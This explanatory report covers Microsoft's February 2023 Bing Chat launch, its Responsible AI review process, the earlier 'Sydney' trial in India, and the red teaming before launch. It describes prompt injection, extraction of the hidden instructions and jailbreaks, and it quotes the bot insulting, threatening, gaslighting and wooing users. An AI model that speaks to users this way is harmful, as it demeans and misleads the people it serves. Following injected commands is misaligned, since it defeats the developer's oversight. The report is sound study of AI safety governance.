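# Microsoft's February 2023 launch of Bing Chat and its pre-release safety review

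## How Microsoft reviewed AI products before release in early 2023

Bing Chat is the chatbot that Microsoft added to its search engine, Bing, in February 2023 and later renamed Copilot. It ran on an early version of GPT-4, a large language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next word). GPT-4 was developed by OpenAI, the company that made ChatGPT, and Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI. On 7 February Microsoft (2023) presented the new Bing as an "AI copilot for the web" and opened a limited preview to people from a waiting list. Bass (2023), who covered the launch for Bloomberg, described Microsoft as trying to gain ground on Google by being first to offer conversational answers in search. Within ten days the bot had argued with users, threatened some and declared its love to a newspaper columnist. It sometimes called itself Sydney, Microsoft's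 internal code name for the chat feature, and the public began using the name for the erratic behaviour. On 17 February Microsoft capped conversations at five exchanges.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 November 2022 | A user complains on Microsoft's support forum that the chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving; Microsoft is testing a Sydney chatbot in India at the time |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
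| 7 February 2023 | Microsoft announces the new Bing and opens the limited preview |
| 8 February 2023 | A Stanford student gets Bing Chat to reveal its hidden instructions |
| From 13 February 2023 | Users and reporters publish conversations in which the bot insults, threatens or woos them |
| 14 February 2023 | Microsoft confirms that the leaked instructions are genuine |
| 17 February 2023 | Microsoft limits each conversation to five exchanges |
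| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4, and Microsoft confirms that Bing Chat has been running on it |

### How Bing Chat produced an answer

Bing Chat combined a language model with a search engine. Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), a description of the product's safeguards last updated in April of that year, says that for each reply the system sent the model the user's message, the recent conversation, the metaprompt and the top search results. Metaprompt is Microsoft's term for a system prompt, the standing instructions sent with every user message. Microsoft used it to set the bot's manner and limits, and gives the example of a line telling the model to communicate in the user's language. The search results supplied current facts and links, since a language model on its own writes from what it learned in training. The recent conversation let the model understand follow-up questions.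 For example, a user who had asked for places within three hours' flight of London could then ask which was warmest, and the model would receive the first question and its answer along with the new question.

A turn is one message and its reply. A session is one continuous conversation, and the model receives its earlier turns as input until the user starts a new session.

Some of the later trouble came from this design. The model receives its instructions, the web pages and the user's words all as text, so a user or a web page can include commands that the model follows instead of the developer's. This is called prompt injection. The model also receives its own earlier replies from the recent conversation, so an odd reply can influence the next one. Microsoft later used the term "conversational drift" for replies that become repetitive, unhelpful or wrong in tone as a session grows long.

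Microsoft also used classifiers, separate programs that looked for harmful content in what users typed and what the model wrote. When a classifier flagged something, the system could withhold the reply, steer the user to another topic or fall back on ordinary search.

When Microsoft launched Bing Chat in February 2023, it did not tell the public which model the product used. It referred only to its own "Prometheus model" and a next-generation model from OpenAI (Neowin, 2023). Prometheus was Microsoft's name for the techniques that connected OpenAI's model to Bing's search results, not a second language model. On 14 March, the day OpenAI unveiled GPT-4, GeekWire quoted Microsoft vice president Yusuf Mehdi telling users of the preview that they had already been trying an early version of GPT-4 for five weeks. During those weeks, members of the public were using a model that OpenAI had not announced,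 and outside researchers had no published test results to compare with what they saw.

### Tay

Microsoft had lost control of a public chatbot before. On 23 March 2016 it released Tay on Twitter, a bot that imitated a 19-year-old American girl and learned from the people who wrote to it. Some users got Tay to post racist and sexist messages, often by telling it to repeat after them, but it also posted offensive messages without such prompting. Microsoft suspended the account 16 hours after the launch, by which time Tay had sent more than 96,000 tweets. The company blamed a coordinated attack by a group of users, apologised, and promised to bring Tay back only when it could better anticipate malicious intent. A week later it accidentally put the bot back online during a test and had to withdraw it again. Microsoft had had little warning from Xiaoice, its similar bot in China, which had held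 more than 40 million conversations since late 2014, apparently without a major incident.

Microsoft's executives describe Tay as the start of their safety work. *Microsoft is upstaging Google in A.I. now* (Mollman, 2023) quotes Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, from a podcast released three days after the Bing launch. Scott said the company had concluded from Tay that it needed to get serious about safety and ethics, not that it should never try again. He added that when OpenAI's new model arrived, "we didn't have as much of that resistance as you would imagine", because staff knew what work a confident launch would take. Sarah Bird, who led responsible AI engineering at Microsoft, called Tay "a very important learning experience" in *Bird's eye view*, an August 2023 interview with CTech.

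Both were speaking for a product they had helped to launch. Scott's remark could also mean, though he did not intend it, that a review process that gives people confidence may make them less cautious. The lesson from Tay concerned users who set out to corrupt a bot. Defences against those users may not stop a bot from turning hostile in a long conversation with someone who is merely curious.

### The Responsible AI Standard

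Microsoft says it adopted six principles for AI in 2018: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. Its Responsible AI Standard is a set of internal rules that translates these principles into work for product teams. Microsoft released the first version internally in autumn 2019. *The building blocks of Microsoft's responsible AI program* (Microsoft, 2021) describes a pilot with ten engineering groups and two customer-facing teams. Some of them struggled with the open-ended text and asked for concrete criteria. Bird was blunter in the CTech interview, saying the first version amounted to "make the system fair", with little guidance on how to do so.

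Microsoft wrote Version 2, which was in force when Bing Chat launched, in response to those complaints. Announcing it in June 2022, the company said that researchers, engineers and policy experts had spent a year on it, and gave an example of an earlier failure (Microsoft, 2022). In March 2020, an academic study had found that speech-to-text products across the industry made nearly twice as many errors for some Black speakers as for white ones. Microsoft examined its own product and found that its pre-release testing had not covered enough of the ways people speak, so it knew well before Bing Chat that a product could pass testing because the tests did not represent its users.

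Microsoft's *Responsible AI Standard, v2* (2022) sets 17 goals, several of which apply directly to chatbots. Fourteen of the goals have numbered requirements, some with recommended tools. The other three, on privacy, security and accessibility, refer teams to separate company rules.

Goal A1 is the Impact Assessment, a document in which a team sets out what its system is for and whom it could harm. The team must complete it early, usually while defining the product, and get "all required approvals" from its reviewers before development starts. The team must review the assessment at least once a year, whenever it adds an intended use, and before the product moves to a new release stage. Moving from a small trial to a public preview appears to count as a new stage. Each organisation's compliance process determines the reviewers, so the Standard does not identify who had to approve Bing.

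Microsoft's accompanying *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Guide* (2022) explains how teams should fill in the form. They sort possible uses into intended uses, misuses and unsupported uses. Unsupported uses are those the team can reasonably foresee but has not designed or tested for. Teams also list predictable failures and who would be harmed by them, and in response to one prompt they imagine a very negative news story about the system. Microsoft said Bing Chat was intended for finding and summarising information, refining a search by conversation, and writing things such as poems and letters. A two-hour conversation about the bot's own wishes fits none of these uses. If the team could have foreseen such conversations, they belonged on the form as an unsupported use, but the Guide did not require anyone to test for them.

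Under Goal A3, fitness for purpose, a team defines the problem its system is meant to solve and chooses measures of performance and types of error. For each, it sets Responsible Release Criteria, the levels the system should meet before release. It then runs the evaluations and records the results. If evidence later shows that the system does not suit a use, the team must either remove that use from its customer materials and tell current customers, close the gap, or discontinue the system.

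The three goals on reliability and safety are the most relevant to what went wrong in February 2023. Under Goal RS1, the team must define reliable and safe behaviour, state an acceptable error rate, and identify the "operational factors" on which safe use depends, with an acceptable range for each. Session length is such a factor, though Microsoft does not list it as an example, because a chatbot may behave well for five turns and badly after fifty. A team that had treated it as one would have had to set a safe range of session lengths before launch and test within it.

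Under Goal RS2, a team should design out any predictable failure that is likely to hurt someone or, if it cannot, build a fallback. For failures that nobody predicted, it must have a plan ready, including how to roll back the whole system, switch off single features and update the model, and how long each would take. For the period after release, Goal RS3 requires the team to set up channels through which customers and the general public can report problems, a procedure for reproducing failures, and a route for passing high-priority issues to the Office of Responsible AI, the central office that oversees these rules. This monitoring is meant to pick up signals such as complaints on public support forums.

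The Standard recommends red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail or cause harm, for finding output that stereotypes or demeans groups of people, but does not make it a general requirement. Microsoft red-teamed Bing Chat before the launch. In its account of the product, Microsoft distinguishes red teaming, which finds instances of a harm, from measurement, which estimates how often the harm occurs.

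If a system misses its criteria for human oversight (Goal A5), the Standard requires the team to consult the reviewers named in the Impact Assessment and write "a plan detailing how the gap will be managed until it can be closed". If it misses its reliability criteria, the team must reassess the intended uses and update the documentation. Neither clause requires the team to delay release until the criterion is met. Approval of the Impact Assessment is a stronger check, but its effectiveness depended on who the reviewers were and how free they felt to refuse.

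Microsoft also counted the limited preview among its safeguards. It wrote in *The new Bing* that admitting people gradually would show how they used and misused the product, so that it could fix problems before a broader release. Bird told CTech that the technology "was not fully tested until it reached the users". This approach makes sense, since no group of testers can reproduce what a large public will try, but it also means that some of the testing took place on people who had signed up for a search engine.

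### Who could stop a release

The Office of Responsible AI, created in 2019, sets the rules and oversees how product teams apply them. Its most direct control over products came from reviewing Sensitive Uses, meaning applications that could seriously affect people. Under the Guide, a use is sensitive if it could affect someone's legal position or life opportunities, risk physical or psychological injury, or threaten human rights. Teams had to report such systems to the Office and meet any further requirements the review produced. The Standard's clearest grant of power to stop a release covered Sensitive Uses that called for extra quality controls. If a system could not meet the release criteria for those controls, the Office would "decide how to proceed".

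Microsoft's training page *Put responsible AI frameworks in action* describes how a case is reviewed, using an example about face recognition. An employee enters the case in a central intake tool. A Responsible AI Champ, an employee who advises colleagues on responsible AI alongside another job, then gathers the facts with the Office and the team and looks for an earlier decision on a similar system. If there is none, or the case needs more expertise, the Champ takes it to a working group of the Aether Committee, a body of Microsoft researchers, engineers and policy specialists. Eric Horvitz's website describes a somewhat different division of labour, in which the review programme moved from Aether to the Office from 2019 on.

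These reviews sometimes ended in refusal. Microsoft said it had processed more than two hundred of them between July 2019 and January 2021. It had turned down a California police department that wanted real-time facial recognition on body-worn and dashboard cameras. In 2022 Microsoft described restricting access to a service that produces synthetic copies of voices, and retiring features that were supposed to read people's emotions from their faces. All of these cases involved technology that Microsoft sells to other organisations. Refusing a customer is a smaller matter than holding back a product with which the chief executive hopes to challenge Google, so these examples are little evidence of how the Office would fare if it tried to hold back such a product.

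*The new Bing* does not say whether Bing Chat went through a Sensitive Uses review. It names the Office as a partner in the work, alongside Aether, the engineering teams and Microsoft Research, but does not mention a report, a ruling or conditions. A search tool does not obviously meet any of the triggers for a review, but a bot that people might confide in for hours could meet the one on psychological injury, and somebody at Microsoft had to decide whether Bing Chat did.

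Aether could advise but had no veto. Microsoft's *Our approach to responsible AI*, from 2020, describes it as an adviser to senior leadership and dates its founding to 2016, though the company's later chronology gives 2017. The Champs had no veto either. In an undated training course, Microsoft describes them as "focusing on informing decision-makers, instead of policing". According to the same course, the Senior Leadership Team, made up of the company's top executives, decides the "most sensitive, novel, and significant" cases of AI development and deployment. A new kind of search engine on an unreleased model was surely novel and significant. So the people with the clearest authority to postpone Bing Chat were also responsible for Microsoft's commercial strategy. This is normal in a company, but it means that the highest level of internal review was not independent of the business.

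The most capable models also went to the Deployment Safety Board, a joint body of Microsoft and OpenAI. *Microsoft's AI Safety Policies* (Microsoft, 2023), a paper for the British government's AI Safety Summit that autumn, describes the board. The two companies set up its processes in 2021 and agreed on capability thresholds. If a model crosses one, the board reviews it before its first release or before its deployment in a product. Staff from both companies document the risks they have found, how they measured them and what they did about them. Microsoft says that GPT-4 went through this process. Microsoft then runs its own review of the model as it works inside a particular product, where further safeguards are possible.

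Officially, Bing Chat faced a review of GPT-4 by both companies and a review of the finished chatbot by Microsoft alone. The summit paper omits most of the information needed to judge the joint review. It does not list the board's members, give its voting rules or state whether either company could overrule a negative decision. It also gives no date for the GPT-4 review, which matters because of a later claim that Microsoft bypassed the board in its trial in India. The paper mentions a Responsible AI Council, co-chaired by Scott and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, where leaders "confront difficult questions", but it does not state whether the council ever discussed the date of the Bing launch.

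In its published rules, Microsoft went beyond general principles and told teams to consider possible failures before building, set criteria, listen to users and keep a way to roll back a release. Most of the rules also left the decision to proceed with people inside the business. The documents that would show how those people decided about Bing Chat, such as the Impact Assessment and the board's file on GPT-4, are not public. Outsiders have to rely on Microsoft's own accounts, records that users left online, and reporters' unnamed sources.

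The same questions therefore apply to each episode, from the trial in India to the repairs after the launch. What information existed at that point about how the bot behaved? Did the Bing team, the Office of Responsible AI, senior executives or OpenAI have it, or only a forum user? What did the Standard and the boards require of the people who had it, and what did those people do?

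## The earlier trial in India

Eleven weeks before Microsoft launched the new Bing, people in India were complaining on Microsoft's public support forum about a Bing chatbot that called itself Sydney. When the posts resurfaced after the launch, critics took them as proof that the company had known how its bot could behave. The strength of that evidence depends on which model was answering users in India and who at Microsoft saw the complaints.

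### The complaints on Microsoft's forum

On 23 November 2022, a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT, a user named Deepa Gupta started a thread titled "this AI chatbot 'Sidney' is misbehaving". According to The Decoder, the trouble began when Gupta told the bot that Sophia, a humanoid robot, was superior to it. Mollman (2023), in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, quotes some of its replies. When Gupta talked of reporting the bot, it answered that nobody would listen, believe or help, and added, "You are irrelevant and doomed." When Gupta suggested sharing screenshots, it called the attempt futile and Gupta delusional or paranoid. The Star's *Microsoft was tuning AI months before disturbing responses arose* (2023) reports that, when asked how to give feedback, the bot replied, "I do not learn or change from your feedback. I am perfect and superior." The software developer Simon Willison (2023)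 noticed that the bot had also become fixated on an invented battle between its creator and Sophia.

Gupta did not stay calm either. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* notes that Gupta swore at the bot, threatened to expose it and grew more aggressive as frustration mounted. A tester could fairly have classed the conversation as provoked, but it started with an unflattering comparison that any search engine user might type, and the Impact Assessment was meant to cover misuse too.

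Other people added to the thread. Al-Sibai's *Microsoft Seems To Have Quietly Tested Bing AI in India Months Ago* describes a 5 December exchange in which the bot insisted that Parag Agrawal was still chief executive of Twitter. When the user correctly objected that Elon Musk now owned the company, the bot accused the user of spreading disinformation. Semafor quotes another user who wanted Microsoft to fix the bot completely or remove it.

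A Microsoft customer service representative replied, "I'm not quite sure I understand your post. Is this regarding a Bing issue?" Her question suggests that the people answering forum posts did not know Bing was testing a chatbot. If so, they would not have known where to send complaints about it.

Neither Mollman nor Al-Sibai could verify that the bot's replies were genuine, and Microsoft did not comment on the exchange when Mollman asked. There is still good reason to think the replies are real, because they closely resemble conversations that other people published in February 2023, which a hoaxer writing in November could not have copied.

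The press did not cover the thread for almost three months. On 20 February 2023 Ben Schmidt, an executive at the data-mapping company Nomic, posted about it on the social network Mastodon, adding that Microsoft seemed to have tried the bot in Indonesia as well. Willison linked to the thread the same day, and by the end of the week several news outlets had covered it. The forum has since gone offline, but Willison noted in July 2025 that an archived copy survives.

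### Microsoft's statements about Sydney

Microsoft had not mentioned an Indian trial when it presented the new Bing. After the thread made the news, its spokespeople said that Sydney was an old code name and that the trial had provided useful lessons. Warren's *Microsoft has been secretly testing its Bing chatbot ‘Sydney’ for years* gave the fullest version, which came from Caitlin Roulston, Microsoft's director of communications. That month, Mikhail Parakhin, who ran advertising and web services, also discussed Sydney on Twitter, and Jordi Ribas, who ran search and AI, did so in an interview that the blog apicciano reposted.

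| Speaker | When and where Microsoft tested | What it tested |
|---|---|---|
| Unnamed spokesperson, to Al-Sibai | Beginning "more than a year ago"; no place given | A chat feature based on "earlier models" |
| Roulston, to Warren | Beginning in India "in late 2020" | A chat feature based on "earlier models" |
| Parakhin, on Twitter, quoted by Semafor | "In several markets for a year" | Sydney |
| Ribas, in the interview on apicciano | In India; no date given | A prototype of the new chatbot |

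The dates are consistent. Late 2020 was more than two years before the launch, so "more than a year ago" was accurate but vague, and Parakhin may have meant only a later stretch of the testing. The phrase "earlier models" is vague in a more important way, because it could cover a simple chatbot from 2020, the system that insulted Gupta in November 2022, or both.

According to Warren's history, Microsoft put its first basic chatbots into Bing in 2017. They used machine reading comprehension, software that finds the answer to a question in a given text, and were much weaker than OpenAI's later models. Microsoft then moved from separate bots for individual websites to a single one, Sydney, that would answer general questions. Users in India and China came across it in the first half of 2021, with a notice calling it experimental, and by the end of that year others had noticed that it gave its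 name as Sydney. In the summer of 2022, OpenAI shared its next model with Microsoft. Ribas called that model "game-changing", and Microsoft built Prometheus around it. Unnamed people familiar with the early work told Warren that Sydney had far less personality until late 2022.

### Which model answered Gupta

A chatbot's manner comes largely from its language model, so replacing the model can make the bot behave quite differently even if the company keeps the name, screen design and code name. If Gupta was talking to a model that Microsoft later discarded, the complaint showed that a Bing chatbot could turn hostile, but it was weak evidence about the model that Microsoft launched. If Gupta was talking to an early version of the launched model, the complaint was a direct report of the fault that made headlines in February.

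The Star agrees with Microsoft that Sydney was an older model. Warren links the November posts to the testing of Prometheus, but qualifies this with "apparently". The date supports Warren's account, because by November Microsoft had had OpenAI's new model for months. So does the remark about personality, since a bot that began insulting people after two bland years had probably received a new model or new instructions. The quarrel about Twitter is consistent with either account. OpenAI's model was trained on data that ended in 2021, so it could easily have been out of date about Musk, but so could an older model.

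According to Ribas's interview, the new Bing used GPT-3.5, the model family behind the first ChatGPT, and Microsoft had received it more than a year earlier. But the preview ran on an early GPT-4, as Fortune (2023) also reported, so the interview either misnamed the model or merged two deliveries from OpenAI. Ribas also said that in November the technology "still was not at the level that we needed", because it made up wrong answers. Bing's leaders had therefore judged the chatbot unready in the same month as Gupta's complaint, but Ribas cited accuracy and did not mention hostility. A team that was mainly checking whether answers were correct could have read many conversations without treating rudeness as a reason to wait.

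The uncertainty about which model was running also weakens one of Microsoft's defences. Parakhin wrote that Sydney had run for a year "with no one complaining" and that there had been "literally zero negative feedback of this type". If most of that year's users were talking to an older and blander model, their lack of complaints was weak evidence of how the new one would behave. Microsoft could not dismiss the complaints because the model was old and still take reassurance from the months without them.

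### The GPT-4 test and the Deployment Safety Board

The question of which model Microsoft had tested in India came back in June 2024, when The New York Times reported a claim by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher in OpenAI's governance division. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted the claim's cautious wording, which gave only what "some employees believed": that Microsoft had put a new and inadequately tested version of GPT-4 into Bing. Microsoft denied it. According to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, the company's spokesman Frank Shaw told the Times that the Indian tests had not involved GPT-4, but Microsoft later confirmed that they had. Madhyamam, an Indian news outlet summarising other reporting, places the confirmation after a New Yorker investigation of April 2026, but that date remains unsettled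 because its summary is the only source. The confirmation came after the denial, so Microsoft had not publicly acknowledged the test for at least sixteen months after the launch.

Microsoft released a model in India before completing a required safety review, according to reporting in The New Yorker by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who drew on more than a hundred interviews and on internal documents. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI #16*, on the blog thezvi, an OpenAI employee asks Tasha McCauley, then an OpenAI board member, whether she knows about "the breach" in India. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning it. The passage calls the model an early version of ChatGPT, while Madhyamam calls it GPT-4. Madhyamam adds that OpenAI had advised against the test. That advice is apparently separate from the warning about the February launch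 that Warren describes in *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about Bing’s bizarre AI responses*.

In May 2026 Rosie Campbell, who had worked at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Piedmont Exedra notes that she appeared in court as a witness for Musk's side. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports her testimony that Microsoft deployed a version of GPT-4 through Bing in India before the joint Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it. She said the model itself did not present a huge risk, but she was concerned about the precedent, because the companies would need people to follow safety procedures reliably as the technology became more powerful. Microsoft's statement in 2023 that GPT-4 had gone through the board does not refute her account, because the review could have taken place between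 the Indian test and the launch. An earlier review might not have caught the chatbot's hostility, since Microsoft describes these reviews as covering what a model is capable of, and a model without dangerous capabilities can still insult users.

It is still unclear which model answered Gupta. Microsoft may have given the early GPT-4 to only some of the people using Sydney in India, and the accounts of the test do not specify the months of 2022 in which it ran. The confirmation does make it harder to dismiss the November complaints as being about an older model. It also shows that Roulston left out the most relevant model when she referred to "earlier models", unless she meant the phrase to include an early version of GPT-4.

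### Whether Microsoft knew in November

On 21 February 2023, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of current AI, made the case against Microsoft in *What did they know, and when did they know it?* His timeline runs from Tay through the Responsible AI Standard of June 2022 to a post of 2 February 2023 in which Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, called for AI to be built responsibly. Marcus ends with the forum thread. He writes that he first took it for a hoax because he could not believe that "the Responsible AI Company" had known in November how badly the bot could behave and had "powered through", forcing Google to abandon its own caution. He then found the thread on Microsoft's website. The Decoder also concluded that Microsoft had known about the bot's quirks.

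The thread is evidence that a user reported the behaviour in public, that other users reported more of it within two weeks, and that one support representative read at least the first post without understanding it. It doesn't show how often the failure occurred, and Microsoft has not published how many people used Sydney in India or how many conversations went wrong. It also doesn't show that the people who decided to launch knew about the reports.

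Other records could show that the complaint had reached those people, but none are public. The forum staff might have forwarded it to Bing's engineers, or the engineers might have opened a bug report. The team might have added hostile replies to its Impact Assessment as a predictable failure. It could also have learned of the problem without the forum, since a company running an experimental chatbot can usually read its replies. Microsoft said that "insights" from the trial had informed the new Bing, so somebody was studying the results, but it did not say what the insights were.

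The two accounts of what the team knew contradict each other. The Star states that Microsoft had spent months adjusting its models to fix aggressive or disturbing responses dating back to November, which would mean that the team knew of the problem. But the paper gives no source for this, and Microsoft said that week only that it continued to "tune" its techniques. Parakhin said that nobody had complained, and later conceded that his team had apparently missed some cases in its analysis. His account is plausible and fits the confused reply on the forum, but it also suited Microsoft, because overlooking a warning was less damaging to the company than ignoring one.

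Windows Central argues that Microsoft must have been either ignorant of its bot's behaviour or negligent in releasing it. The team may instead have seen hostile replies, changed the model or its instructions, and believed that it had solved the problem, which would reconcile The Star's report with the launch. In that case, the review would have failed at the last step, checking that the fix worked in the kind of conversation that had caused the trouble.

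The charge that Microsoft should have known needs much less evidence. The Standard's monitoring rules, which applied after release, covered complaints on public support forums. Members of the public were already using the bot, though a team might have argued that an experiment in a few countries was not a release. Kevin Scott later said of the February conversations that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab", but the Indian users had been using the bot outside the lab. Semafor's reporter was willing to forgive executives for not reading a few forum posts, but not for failing to expect that a chatbot would behave erratically when users provoked it.

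Competition is a poor explanation for the first missed chance, because ChatGPT had not come out when Gupta posted, and the representative who failed to recognise the product was not rushing to beat Google. It is a more plausible explanation for the next eleven weeks, when Microsoft had the new model, a growing rival in ChatGPT and a launch to prepare. Microsoft could still have looked again at what people in India had written during that time.

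## The tests before launch and what they missed

Before launching the new Bing, Microsoft had about five months to test OpenAI's new model and then the chatbot it built around that model. The tests revealed serious problems, and Microsoft says it built defences against them. But it says it learned only after the launch that a long conversation could change the chatbot's tone.

Almost everything public about the tests comes from Microsoft. It published *The new Bing*, and three of the people responsible gave interviews: Sarah Bird; Natasha Crampton, the chief responsible AI officer; and Hanna Wallach, who led the research on harmful content for Bing Chat. These accounts describe the test methods in some detail but don't include the number of testers, the bot's failure rate or the length of the longest test conversation.

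### Testing the raw model

Microsoft received the model in the summer of 2022. In Microsoft's *Seven things to know about Responsible AI*, an interview from soon after the launch, Crampton says the company immediately assembled a group to probe it. Wallach said on a Microsoft Research podcast in September 2023 that the Aether Committee began a rapid evaluation while she was away from the office. She stressed that it was a starting point for longer work and that nobody intended it to be comprehensive.

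The evaluators found that the model wrote more fluently and reasoned better than its predecessor, GPT-3, but that many of GPT-3's risks remained and some had perhaps grown. The model could stereotype and demean groups of people, make up facts and write highly persuasive text. It could also pull together scientific and technical knowledge quickly, which might help someone with bad intentions. Wallach's list does not mention a bot taking offence or becoming attached to a user, though she was summarising a year later and may have left things out.

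From late summer Microsoft and OpenAI red-teamed the model together, without any added safeguards. Testing this way lets a company see what its filters will have to catch. According to Microsoft, the testers tried to produce harmful replies, find ways to misuse the model and learn what it could and could not do. OpenAI used the results to develop the model further, and Microsoft used them to plan protections for Bing. One result became public at the launch. Technophiles' *Microsoft Taps ChatGPT to Boost Bing—and Beat Google* reports Bird saying that early tests had shown the tool could help someone plan an attack on a school, and that it could now recognise and resist such requests.

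These tests could reveal little about Bing Chat's manner. Microsoft set that manner through the metaprompt, and a raw model has none.

### Testing the finished chatbot

Microsoft then had experts from several disciplines red-team the Bing product itself in "numerous rounds" before the limited preview, mainly to learn how hostile users could exploit it. Another group, whom Microsoft calls stress-testers, looked for risks that could arise in harmless use, according to the company's 2023 paper for the British AI Safety Summit.

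The stress tests were Microsoft's best chance of finding the February failures in advance, since many of the users who ran into them were merely curious. Whether the testers could realistically have found them depends on what Microsoft asked them to do. Someone evaluating a search engine will probably ask about holidays or homework, get an answer and start again. Few would spend two hours in one session asking the bot about its wishes unless told to.

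Testing for harm to ordinary users was also fairly new at Microsoft. The company had set up its AI Red Team in 2018, with roots in computer security. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024) says that this work had "recently" expanded to risks involving people who mean no harm. Bing's stress-testers may have been a separate group, which would explain why they were already at work before February 2023. According to the same report, Microsoft's formal requirements for generative AI date from 2023, so the Bing team may have done most of its testing before those rules existed. Microsoft did not say until the autumn of 2023 that it was putting processes in place for the AI Red Team, which is independent of the product groups, to test every high-risk generative product.

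Red teaming a language model also takes more repetition than testing ordinary software. The model's output is partly random, so the same message may get a harmless reply on one attempt and a threatening one on the next. Microsoft says it therefore runs several rounds of red teaming within one operation.

The Decoder, writing later about Microsoft's red teaming, doubted that Bing Chat had gone through extensive security testing, mainly because of how the bot behaved after launch. Too little testing could explain that behaviour, but so could extensive testing aimed at other problems.

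### How Microsoft measured harm

Red teaming gave Microsoft examples of harm, but to tell whether a safeguard worked, the company needed to know how often harm occurred. Wallach ran a small team that had spent eight months working on a method for measuring unfairness, such as stereotyping, in AI systems. A couple of months after she first heard of GPT-4, she learned that it was going into Bing and joined the project. Her team had to extend its method to open-ended text, conversations of several turns and other kinds of harmful content. The team had already looked at public test sets and found that many did not clearly define what they measured.

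The April 2023 edition of *The new Bing* outlines the resulting pipeline. *A Framework for Automated Measurement of Responsible AI Harms* (Magooda, Helyar and colleagues, 2023), which Wallach and Bird co-wrote, describes a similar method in more detail.

First, experts write templates for conversations that might lead to a particular harm. One of Wallach's examples is a question about how to convince a sister that dating a certain kind of person is sinful. The team fills the blanks in each template from word lists, turning it into many questions, each aimed at a specific prejudice.

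Next, a language model receives the completed template as instructions and plays the user in a conversation with the chatbot. In one example from the paper, the model plays a man called John who is searching the web. John mentions that he has read about a topic, such as the Champions League schedule, and asks for more information in the following turns.

GPT-4 then labels the transcripts. Microsoft adapted its instructions from the guidelines its expert linguists use, which ran to 20 pages for hate speech, Bird told CTech. The team compared GPT-4's labels with human ones and revised the instructions until the two agreed well enough. Microsoft calls the agreement on Bing "significant" but gives no figure. Magooda and colleagues give figures for a different task, judging whether 266 answers were supported by the text supplied with them. On a five-point scale, GPT-4 and the human labellers chose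 the same score 60% of the time and came within one point 80.5% of the time. These rates are hard to judge because the researchers had not yet measured how often two humans agree.

The last step is to calculate the defect rate, which is the number of defective conversations divided by the number tested. The experts decide in advance what counts as a defect, for example violent content that scores 7 or more on a ten-point scale. If 30 of 1,000 conversations are defective, the rate is 3%. Microsoft says it updates the pipeline whenever it changes the product or its safeguards, to assess the effect.

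This is a good way to compare two versions of a chatbot. In a trial on three unnamed models, Magooda and colleagues found that one revealed its hidden instructions in 79.4% of the test conversations and the other two in just over half. But they warn against treating these rates as the true frequency of harm. A rate of 0% means only that the system failed none of the tests in the set. The simulated user may not behave like a real one, and GPT-4 may overlook harmful text, so the researchers advise treating the amount of harmful content found as a minimum.

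### What existed at the launch

The April 2023 document describes its pipeline as "updated" and covers work from before and after the launch without always distinguishing the two. Microsoft (2024) revised the document a year after the launch but left the account of the testing almost unchanged, including the word "updated".

On 7 February, according to Windows Central's live blog of the launch event, Bird told the audience that Microsoft had built a conversation simulator that played a hostile user, and that the team worked with linguists to classify the replies. The simulator therefore existed before users arrived. Crampton says the company had worked out how to measure the main problems by November 2022. The automatic labelling is harder to date.

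| Part of the testing | In place at the launch? |
|---|---|
| Red teaming of GPT-4 and of the Bing product | Yes, according to Microsoft |
| Stress tests by people not trying to break the bot | Yes, according to Microsoft |
| Simulated conversations | Yes; Bird described them that day |
| Labelling with the help of linguists | Yes; Bird described it that day |
| Labelling by GPT-4 | Unclear; Microsoft described it in April 2023 |
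| Tests based on problems found in the preview | No |
| Knowledge that long sessions changed the bot's tone | No, according to Microsoft |

### The harms Microsoft scored

Microsoft says it built new measures against three kinds of harm: jailbreaks, which are attempts to make the model drop its rules; harmful content, which is the widest category; and ungrounded content, which means statements that the search results or the system's other inputs do not support. In early evaluations, ungrounded content seemed more common when people asked for calculations, company earnings, exact dates or prices.

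The harms named do not include a hostile or lovesick tone over a long session. Some of what users saw in February might still have counted as harmful content. Wallach said in the podcast that a chatbot must not threaten violence, although it may describe violence when it retells the plot of a film. She did not say whether Microsoft had that rule in February. Other replies did not fit the categories well. Telling a user that he is stubborn and deluded is unpleasant, but guidelines on hate speech are mainly about attacks on groups. A declaration of love is not harmful as text and would be welcome in a poem the user had asked for, so a careful labeller could correctly pass it.

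To count such replies as defects, Microsoft first had to decide how a search engine's chatbot should talk about itself and its users. When CTech asked Bird about Sydney six months after the launch, she said that "when is it OK to behave in a humanlike way" was still a question for researchers and linguists. Wallach said more generally that developers have to specify what their product may and may not do. If no rule covers a behaviour, nothing counts as a defect, and the defect rate for that behaviour stays at zero whatever the bot does.

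Testing before launch also appears to have missed a problem with long sessions. In *The new Bing*, Microsoft says it discovered conversational drift during the preview period, and CTech puts the change at around 15 questions. The testers knew that conversations have several turns and had built a simulator for that reason. Either they rarely let a session run long enough, or they did and nobody was scoring the tone, but Microsoft has not said which.

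### How many sessions it takes to find a rare failure

Testers can easily miss a failure that only appears in long sessions, even with a large random sample, but it is much easier to find if they deliberately test long sessions. Suppose 1% of sessions are long, 2% of those go badly and short sessions never do (these rates are illustrative, not Microsoft's figures). The overall failure rate would then be 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002, or 1 session in 5,000.

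A tester who checks *n* random sessions has a chance of (1 − 0.0002)ⁿ of seeing no failure at all. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, that number has to fall to 0.05:

*n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.9998 ≈ 15,000

If one session in 5,000 failed, a team that checked 1,000 sessions would have had about an 18% chance of seeing the problem. After launch, a million sessions would produce about 200 failures, and screenshots from a few users are enough to make the news.

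Now suppose the tester makes every session long. The failure rate in the sample is 2%, and the same calculation gives:

*n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.98 ≈ 150

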